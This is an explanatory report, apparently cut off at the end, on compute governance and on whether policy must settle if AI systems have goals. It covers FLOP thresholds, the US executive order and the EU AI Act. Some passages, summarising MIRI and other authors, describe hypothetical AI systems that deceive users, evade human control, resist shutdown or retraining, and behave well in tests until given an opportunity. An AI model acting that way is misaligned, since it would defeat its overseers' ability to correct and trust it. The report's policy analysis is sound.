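# Compute governance and the question of whether AI systems have goals

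## What compute governance is and why it seems not to depend on AI having goals

Compute governance is the use of computing power to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both computing power and the chips that supply it. Governments practise compute governance when they require companies to report very large calculations, restrict exports of advanced chips, or buy computing time for universities. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with rival states among the policy's aims. Some defenders of compute governance mainly fear what people will do with AI systems, while others mainly fear that the systems will act against human wishes. Controls on chips and calculations seem to address both fears, because a chip does the same arithmetic whatever the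 purpose behind it.

### Compute and how to count it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that a computer multiplies and adds with an input to produce an output. Building one takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. During training, the developer runs the network on a very large body of data and adjusts the parameters step by step to improve its outputs. During inference, someone runs the trained model to get an answer, and the parameters don't change. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer. However, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that inference uses most AI compute overall, because popular models answer so many requests.

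The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in FLOP, and the two are easy to confuse. For a language model, a short formula gives the size of the run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or 2N operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

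Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, makes a good worked example because Meta published the figures. Its developers reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it has 405 billion parameters and that they trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. The formula omits the work of relating a passage's tokens to one another, which grows with the passage's length. In the main part of this model's training, where passages were about 8,000 tokens long, that work adds only about 4 per cent. Some other models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

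A second method calculates compute from the hardware. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. Meta used up to about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining some 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days of continuous running. An inspector could therefore check a developer's claim about a model against a data centre's records, at least roughly. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 per cent.

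The total depends partly on convention. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private artificial training data. It leaves out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when a new model is trained on the parent's outputs, which is called distillation. Two models with the same FLOP count may therefore have required very different amounts of computation.

### Four properties that make compute governable

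Sastry and colleagues are nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, some of them at OpenAI. They give four reasons to think that governments can control compute more effectively than the other ingredients of AI.

Large-scale compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw tens of megawatts. The H100s used to train Llama 3.1 405B could draw more than 11 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

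Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

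Compute is also measurable. An official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but no comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where some of the paper's contributors work, compares this with uranium enrichment. Each of the dual-use nuclear products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies that can do them.

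Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their judgements and not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

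Much compute policy concerns training because governments have a much better opportunity to intervene while a model is being trained than afterwards. Training occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas a finished model is a file that people can copy, steal or publish, and a single copy runs on comparatively little hardware. During training, a government can learn who is building what (visibility), direct chips towards some projects and away from others (allocation), or make developers keep to rules (enforcement).

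All four properties are facts about hardware and the companies that make it. None of them concerns anybody's intentions, human or artificial.

### Misuse, misalignment and the dispute over goals

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system behaving in ways that its developers and users did not want, without anyone intending the harm. Sastry and colleagues give examples of both in a single passage, which mentions pathogens and computer viruses that people might design with a model, and future models that might pursue unintended goals on their own and spread through networks like a worm. Such a model could do much the same damage to networks as a virus that someone used a model to write.

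A system can be misaligned without having goals, since it may behave badly because its training rewarded the wrong thing. But the most serious fears concern goal-directed systems, whose behaviour is best explained by their pursuing an outcome across changing circumstances. People disagree about whether AI systems are or will become goal-directed. One view is that they are tools. A person supplies the aim, the model produces text or actions in response, and any apparent persistence comes from the instructions and from the software that runs the model repeatedly. The opposing view is that training that rewards success on long tasks will tend to produce systems that hold to an outcome and find ways around obstacles, and that this outcome need not be the one the developer intended. The dispute is hard to settle by observation because both views predict the same behaviour from a system that is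 doing what its user asked. Their predictions differ only where instructions run out or conflict with what training has instilled.

### The indifference argument

The argument that policy need not wait until we know whether AI systems have goals can be called the indifference argument, since its conclusion is meant to hold either way. Sastry and colleagues supply most of the material for it, although they do not present it in this form.

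1. An AI system can do severe harm only if it is highly capable, whether a person directs it or it acts in ways that nobody wanted.
2. Building a highly capable system takes a large amount of compute. (*Later evidence puts the most strain on this premise.*)
3. Governments can observe large amounts of compute and can restrict them.
4. Therefore, by watching or limiting compute, governments can find out who is building highly capable systems, or hold those systems back. (From 2 and 3.)
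5. Therefore governments can reduce the risk of severe harm without first settling who or what would direct the capability. (From 1 and 4.)

The claim that severe harm requires high capability is plausible on either view of AI, provided that "severe" means something like a mass-casualty attack or a loss of control over important systems. Weak systems also do harm, especially when millions of people use them, but people don't propose controls on chips because of that kind of harm. The claim that governments can observe and restrict compute depends on the four properties, and it would be weaker if developers learned to split a training run efficiently across many small data centres.

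The link from capability to compute, by contrast, is an empirical regularity that could change. The evidence for it was strong. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. They estimated that ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent when the developer uses it optimally, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Companies acted on the finding. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to Sastry and colleagues. However, error in predicting text is not the same as the ability to do something dangerous, and skill at a particular task can improve suddenly.

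Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, differences in training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold among the major developers alone. The premise that high capability needs much compute was therefore fair for the leading models of that period, but not for any given level of ability, which takes less compute to reach over time. Even for leading models, the premise now looks less certain. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, who had co-led the 2020 scaling study and was by then at the AI company Anthropic, said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders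 had expected, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Specialised models are an exception because they can be very good at one thing with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a general model such as GPT-4 needed. If a comparable biological model proved dangerous, the danger would almost certainly lie in what a person did with it, since a program that predicts protein shapes is unlikely to have goals of its own. The case for a much lower compute threshold for such models therefore rests almost entirely on concern about misuse rather than misalignment.

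The step to the conclusion also needs qualifying, because limits on training compute restrain systems that do not exist yet and do little about models already in circulation. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download, for $200 on a single chip, which is too little compute to reach any threshold on large training runs.

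### The instrument, the line and the trigger

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes rather little. It gives no number, and it doesn't establish whether to monitor compute or limit it. People who accept the argument may still disagree about three separate things.

Compute governance works through compute itself, rather than through, for example, tests of what a model can do or liability for the damage it causes. The indifference argument bears directly on this choice, and the two concerns should be easiest to reconcile here.

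A threshold is the amount of compute, or the kind of chip, at which a rule begins to apply. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order, so people who favour thresholds can still disagree about whether one should cover it. Concern about misuse naturally suggests a threshold tied to a fixed level of ability. Instructions for making a pathogen remain just as dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall as models need less compute to reach it. Concern about misalignment less obviously calls for a fixed level. If the main danger lies in the most capable systems of the day, the threshold could stay near the frontier and rise with it.

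A developer that crosses the compute threshold may have to report the training run, carry out safety tests, obtain a licence or stop altogether. Reporting takes little effort and gives both camps useful information. For the stronger measures, timing matters. A check before release may be early enough if the danger comes from malicious users, as long as nobody steals the model first, but it may be too late if the danger comes from the system itself. Sastry and colleagues note that a model pursuing unintended goals could do harm while its developer is still running it internally. The risk might even be greater then, they add, because the model could more easily reach the company's private code and its own weights.

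This report uses seven laws, controls and proposals, beginning with the 2023 US executive order, to test whether the two concerns lead to the same policy instrument, threshold and trigger.

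## Who supports compute controls, who rejects them, and why

If the indifference argument is sound, people with different fears about AI should recommend the same policy, and they largely do. Some supporters of compute controls want to keep terrorists from getting help with weapons. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task, to kill everyone. However, some people who doubt that AI systems will develop dangerous goals reject the controls, and their reasons show what the agreement depends on.

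### Supporters and their reasons

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed special rules for frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 contributors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They write that severe harm could occur "via misuse or accident". Their examples of dangerous abilities are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, attacking computer systems on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. Only the last is mainly a fear about the system itself. They write that it is unclear whether models will develop the ability and the tendency to deceive their users, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility.

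Their reasons for regulating developers, and not only users, don't depend on whether AI systems have goals either. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning as developers train larger models, and testers cannot try every possible task. Safeguards on a released model can fail. Models also spread quickly. In 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them publicly online.

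Regulators cannot test a model's abilities before it exists, but developers plan the compute for a large training run in advance because it is so expensive. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider a threshold for training compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size cost roughly $100 million at the time, so the rule would have spared academics and small companies. Anderljung and colleagues admit that any such threshold will cover some harmless models. They suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation.

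*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports chip controls mainly because of terrorism, an argument that involves only human intentions. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want states to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences for sales and a record of where each chip is. They argue that great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, they say, so governments have to limit what these groups can do, whatever they intend.

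The same three authors also fear losing control of AI, which they think could happen in three ways. First, companies and armies might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer manage without the machines. Competition would drive this process even if the machines had no goals. Second, someone might release a capable AI agent with instructions to survive and spread, in which case a person would have supplied the goal. Third, developers might lose control during recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems and each round speeds up the next. The system's own goals matter most in this third case, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe that today's models acquire values that nobody programmed. But their remedies for loss of control are mostly the threat of sabotage between states and close monitoring inside the laboratory,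 so their case for controlling chips would be almost as strong if AI systems turned out to have no goals.

Concern about hostile states leads to similar advice. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on who may run powerful models and checks on who rents computing power through the cloud, because an adversary would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two. This argument also does not depend on what the AI system might want.

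The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues in *The Problem* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. The argument depends on AI systems having goals. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", which does not require human-like desires. Stockfish, a chess program, does this on a chessboard. It changes its moves when an opponent blocks its plans, and keeps playing for a win.

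MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks require persistence, so companies that want AI to do them will build goal-oriented systems, but without a reliable way to give those systems the intended goal. In MIRI's view, a system with some other goal would have reason to resist being shut down or retrained, since either would interfere with that goal. If the system were much more capable than people, they would be unable to stop it. Most of this argument depends on the claim that AI systems will have goals.

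Yet the first measure MIRI asks for, an "off switch", would look familiar to someone worried about terrorists. Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that this will attract people who would not support a ban, because it would also help with smaller failures, such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a health emergency. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI favour an off switch because they expect that the world will need to halt frontier AI. But they call it valuable "even for those skeptical about alignment concerns", since the same powers would help against terrorism and instability between states. MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*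 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also lists both misuse and misalignment.

Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to stating the indifference argument outright. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Rob Wiblin suggested that Heim worked mainly on misuse. Heim disagreed and said that he tended to be "agnostic" about which part of the problem he was addressing. He explained that taking chips away from someone stops that person from misusing them, may also stop a careless developer from building a misaligned system, and slows down change that institutions might struggle to keep up with. He also called compute a "blunt tool" that always needs other policies alongside it.

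### How much the supporters agree on

The texts agree on using compute controls, but much less on what to do with them. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for developing or releasing frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They prefer to make developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause great harm. MIRI wants a halt, but Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary one because they think armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it.

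Barnett and Scher rated how dangerous four possible futures would be, and their ratings show how far the two concerns can diverge.

| Possible future | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| An international off switch, followed by a halt | Low | Low |
| A US government project that races to develop advanced AI | High | Low |
| Private development under light regulation | High | High |
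| Rival states slowing AI by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low |

These are opinions from people who already favour the halt, but the contrast between the first two rows is plausible. A guarded government project could keep powerful models away from terrorists and still build a system that it could not control. Chip controls would support either future, because a government that can deny chips to others can also collect them for itself. Someone who fears only misuse might accept that result, but MIRI would consider it a disaster.

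It is hard to say how common each motive is among researchers. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that leading laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it concerned the laboratories' own practices, not government controls on compute. The wider public has other reasons for wanting a slowdown. In the LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) reports that many acquaintances who know little about AI safety want one because they fear for people's jobs. josefely also cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 per cent of US adults said that AI was developing too fast. Neither survey breaks down researchers' support for compute controls by what they mainly fear, so the arguments are better evidence on that point than the surveys.

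### The case for resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people and institutions learn to use it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and catastrophe from a misaligned system is a speculative worry. They oppose compute controls even though, according to the indifference argument, seeing AI as a tool should make no difference to their position, because terrorists could still misuse it.

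They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They think such policies are unworkable in the long run, partly because criminals can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but that helps less as training gets cheaper, and a government trying to keep the limits effective would have to intrude on ever smaller users of computers.

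If compute controls succeeded, fewer companies could build advanced models, and those companies would gain power. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. A society that had relied on keeping dangerous abilities scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They would put most defences close to where the harm happens. A model usually lacks the information to distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can look for other signs of fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. These measures work regardless of who built the attacker's model or how much compute it took.

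The main argument against relying on resilience is that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a virus multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power and water systems may run for years, sometimes decades, with known software flaws, because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the software's developer no longer exists. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defensive technology can be relied on, and they too use biological weapons as their example. Neither paper answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly, but both raise a question that partly decides the dispute, which is whether attack is easier than defence. The answer probably varies from field to field. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a technology which favours defenders should spread widely, and they note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome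 browser, is in a much better position than a power station. Their case against relying on resilience is therefore strong for engineered diseases but weaker for everyday computer crime.

Supporters can also reply that controls give society time to become more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues say that denying AI to terrorists is not a permanent solution but gives governments a chance to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen essential services. Heim took a similar view in 2023. A leading training run then needed more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, and he thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were doing this. He and Wiblin expected that cheaper training would eventually let many more people do it, and that society would then have to rely on defence. The limits might last somewhat longer if good results also require a lot of compute each time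 someone uses a model. Heim later described this use of compute as a new paradigm that does not replace the old one, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*.

Heim largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about where things are heading, but they differ over whether a delay is worth its drawbacks. Heim hopes that in the later period governments and large companies will still have better models than criminals and can use them for protection. Wiblin imagined guardian systems that would watch the internet and stop attacks faster than any person could follow. That would concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor fear. It would also bring back the question that compute controls were supposed to avoid, because people who depend on these systems need to know whether they will stick to their assigned purpose.

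Supporters concede that controls could concentrate power. Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could entrench the companies that hold licences, that companies could dominate the regulator, and that governments could abuse their new powers. They suggest strong competition policy and wide access to low-risk systems as partial remedies. Several contributors to their paper worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. That article is about AI safety laws in general, and a company may profit from a warning that is also true. Still, such conflicts of interest are a good reason to let people without a stake in the market set the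 thresholds.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of compute controls about how dangerous highly capable AI would be, rather than about whether it has goals. The indifference argument begins from the claim that an AI system can do severe harm only if it is highly capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. But supporters also assume that high capability in the wrong hands, or under nobody's control, would be so dangerous that other defences could not contain it without unacceptable drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they distinguish what a system can do from the power that people and institutions give it. Of two people who think AI is merely a tool, one may support controls on chips for fear that the tool will help a terrorist make a virus, while the other may trust vaccines and email filters. The case for compute controls can therefore be made without settling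 whether AI has goals, but only to people who already share the assumption about dangerous capability.

### The cost of ignoring goals

Some people who think that goals matter a great deal also object to compute thresholds. They argue that if only goal-directed systems are likely to escape human control, a threshold in FLOP sorts models by the wrong property, burdening large systems that have no goals and missing small ones that do.

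"Scientist AI", which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025, is the clearest example of a large system of this kind. It would form theories about the world and estimate how likely each answer to a question is, but it would not act to bring anything about. Its designers expect more compute to make it more accurate and safer, and hope to use it for research and as a check on AI agents. An ordinary compute threshold would treat it like an agent of the same size.

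The best reply is that nobody can yet certify from outside that a system lacks goals. Inspectors can judge goals only from a model's behaviour or its internal workings, which researchers understand poorly. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Anderljung and colleagues call this a known phenomenon in machine learning, and MIRI adds that a capable system with the wrong goals would have good reason to behave well until it had a real opportunity to pursue them. If the law exempted systems without goals, every developer would have an incentive to claim the exemption, and officials would have no reliable way to check.

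Even an honest certificate might not stay accurate, because developers can give a finished model tools, train it further or build it into a larger program. Someone could repeatedly ask a question-answering system which action would best achieve some outcome, and have another program carry out each answer. The combination would behave like an agent even though the model had not changed. MIRI would go further and say that a system can't be good at long, difficult projects without being goal-directed in the relevant sense. Bengio's proposal depends partly on people being able to get much of the benefit of advanced AI without giving it such projects.

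People who fear misuse argue that a system without goals may still be dangerous. A machine that accurately answered every question about viruses would be very useful to a terrorist, so they think the threshold is right to cover it. The objection that the rule covers too much is therefore persuasive only to someone who worries mainly about misalignment.

The strength of this argument depends on what the law requires above the compute threshold. If developers only have to report a training run, or test the model before release, the makers of a goal-free system lose little. A ban on large training runs would harm them far more, since it could stop work on what might be a safer kind of AI. It would also remove a reason to choose a goal-free design, because the developer would face the same ban either way. A law could let developers seek an exemption and put the burden of proof on them, but officials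 would have to be able to judge the evidence. Anderljung and colleagues attempted the apparently easier task of separating general-purpose models from narrow ones, and found none of the definitions they considered fully satisfactory.

The complaint about small systems is weaker as an argument about goals. Stockfish pursues its goal relentlessly and runs on a laptop, but it is harmless because it can only play chess. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that was instructed to cause harm and achieved nothing. A small agent becomes a serious danger only when it is also very capable. If better algorithms make that possible on little compute, the threshold will miss the agent, just as it will miss a small model that helps terrorists. The remedy in both cases is to measure capability better or to lower the threshold.

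## The first legal thresholds, in the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act

The US executive order of October 2023 set the first legal threshold for training compute, and the EU AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold ten times lower. Developers of models above either threshold mainly had to inform officials about them, and the EU also required developers to test and secure them. Neither law banned models above its threshold. People who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment can both support such rules. But the US order also set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which addresses misuse rather than misalignment.

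### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. The definition covered both misuse and misalignment, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

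A company cannot easily tell from this definition whether its next model will qualify, so the order set numerical thresholds to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose others.

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as records of DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training |
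| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with very fast connections between its machines | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

A model's developer had to report current and planned training, protections against theft, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful or unexpected. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on red-teaming, the report had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run those tests. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

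A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs at least 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed, the run takes about 29 days. Officials would therefore have known of any single site that could train a reportable model in less than about a month.

Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional threshold for this rule was also 10^26 operations, although the worry was entirely about human hackers. The use of the same number for both purposes suggests that nobody had derived it from a particular scenario. It was simply more compute than had been used to train existing models. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, by July 2024, no developer had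 officially reported a model trained with that much compute.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it, along with many others, when he took office in January 2025, according to the law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### The biological threshold

The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million. At the same price per operation, a 10^23 run costs about $70,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford.

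The order does not explain the number, but its other provisions make the fear behind it fairly clear. A separate part deals with people misusing AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, especially biological weapons. In it, Biden commissioned a study of how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data, and called for better checks on orders placed with companies that make synthetic DNA. The fear is that someone could use a specialised model to design a dangerous organism or toxin and then buy the DNA needed to make it. Specialised models can be very capable with little compute, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them all.

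A concern about misalignment seems unlikely to have produced the same threshold, since hardly anyone expects a model of protein sequences to develop goals. Such a model might suggest a harmful molecule to a scientist who wanted a medicine, which would count as misalignment in the broad sense because nobody intended the harm. But the scientist would normally test the molecule and follow safety rules before using it, whereas a terrorist would try to get around such precautions. A misaligned general-purpose system might also use a biological model as a tool, but the main danger would then lie in the general-purpose system, for which the order already had the higher threshold.

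People who fear misalignment thus have some reason to accept the biological threshold but little reason to propose it. Their own special rule would probably have covered different models, such as those trained to work alone on long tasks or to do AI research. The order had no lower threshold for such models.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations had weaknesses even as a precaution against misuse. Heim and Koessler distinguish specialised biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. For the specialised tools, researchers have not firmly established that more compute brings more capability, and data quality matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. The threshold was also too high to cover AlphaFold 2, and one low enough to cover such tools would apply to a great many developers. A compute threshold might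 work better for the biological language models, but the evidence for this is also limited.

### How the EU AI Act classifies models

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, imposes basic duties, such as documentation, on all providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. Providers have further duties for any model "with systemic risk". The Act's preamble (European Union, 2024) gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health as examples of such risks. It also links the risks to both misuse and a model's level of autonomy, so the Act, like the American order, is based on both concerns.

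Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission may also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training has finished, which suits people who fear misalignment.

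When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That leaves little room for a developer to argue that its system is safe because it has no goals. A model without goals that could give instructions for making a pathogen would presumably stay in the category.

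The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. This power partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models, but only if someone notices such a model. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must also keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk.

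Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. Providers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice or by other means.

The Act also counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and that developers may repeat it many times. Including it made little difference to the totals then. But in these later stages developers often reward a model for completing tasks, so people who fear misalignment have a particular reason to watch them, however little compute they use.

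The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it doesn't give a formula or say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more small developers would otherwise have to comply. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean a group of models that changes as the frontier advances, which would require a rising threshold. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

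### Why a threshold should be a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that officials should use compute to decide which models to examine, but not which risks are acceptable. They reason that compute measures danger only indirectly. More training compute usually lowers a model's error in predicting text. Lower error usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. Each link is imperfect, so the connection between compute and risk is weaker than any single link. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself, neither of which depends on the size of a training run.

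Compute is still a practical first measure because officials can learn how much a model will use before it exists. It is also hard to evade, since a developer cannot easily use less compute without making the model worse.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and perhaps temporary precautions, such as stronger protection against theft. The test results should determine which safety measures are necessary, and a developer should be able to drop any precaution they show to be unnecessary. European law already treats large websites in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses, but its size alone does not prove that it is harmful.

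Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, place compute thresholds alongside two other kinds.

| Threshold | What it measures | Proposed use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Choosing models for closer examination | Only loosely related to risk |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Deciding when a model needs more safety measures, or a pause | Leaves out attackers' intentions and society's defences |
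| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to decide where capability thresholds should lie | Estimates are still very unreliable |

Other industries use risk thresholds directly. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a plant unacceptable if it creates a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure reliably for an AI model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and base their decisions on tests for those abilities.

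Both concerns can accept a filter of this kind because mistakes cost little. Suppose that p is the probability that a model above the threshold would cause a disaster, L is the resulting loss, r is the share of the loss that a legal duty would prevent, and c is the cost of the duty. The duty is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > c

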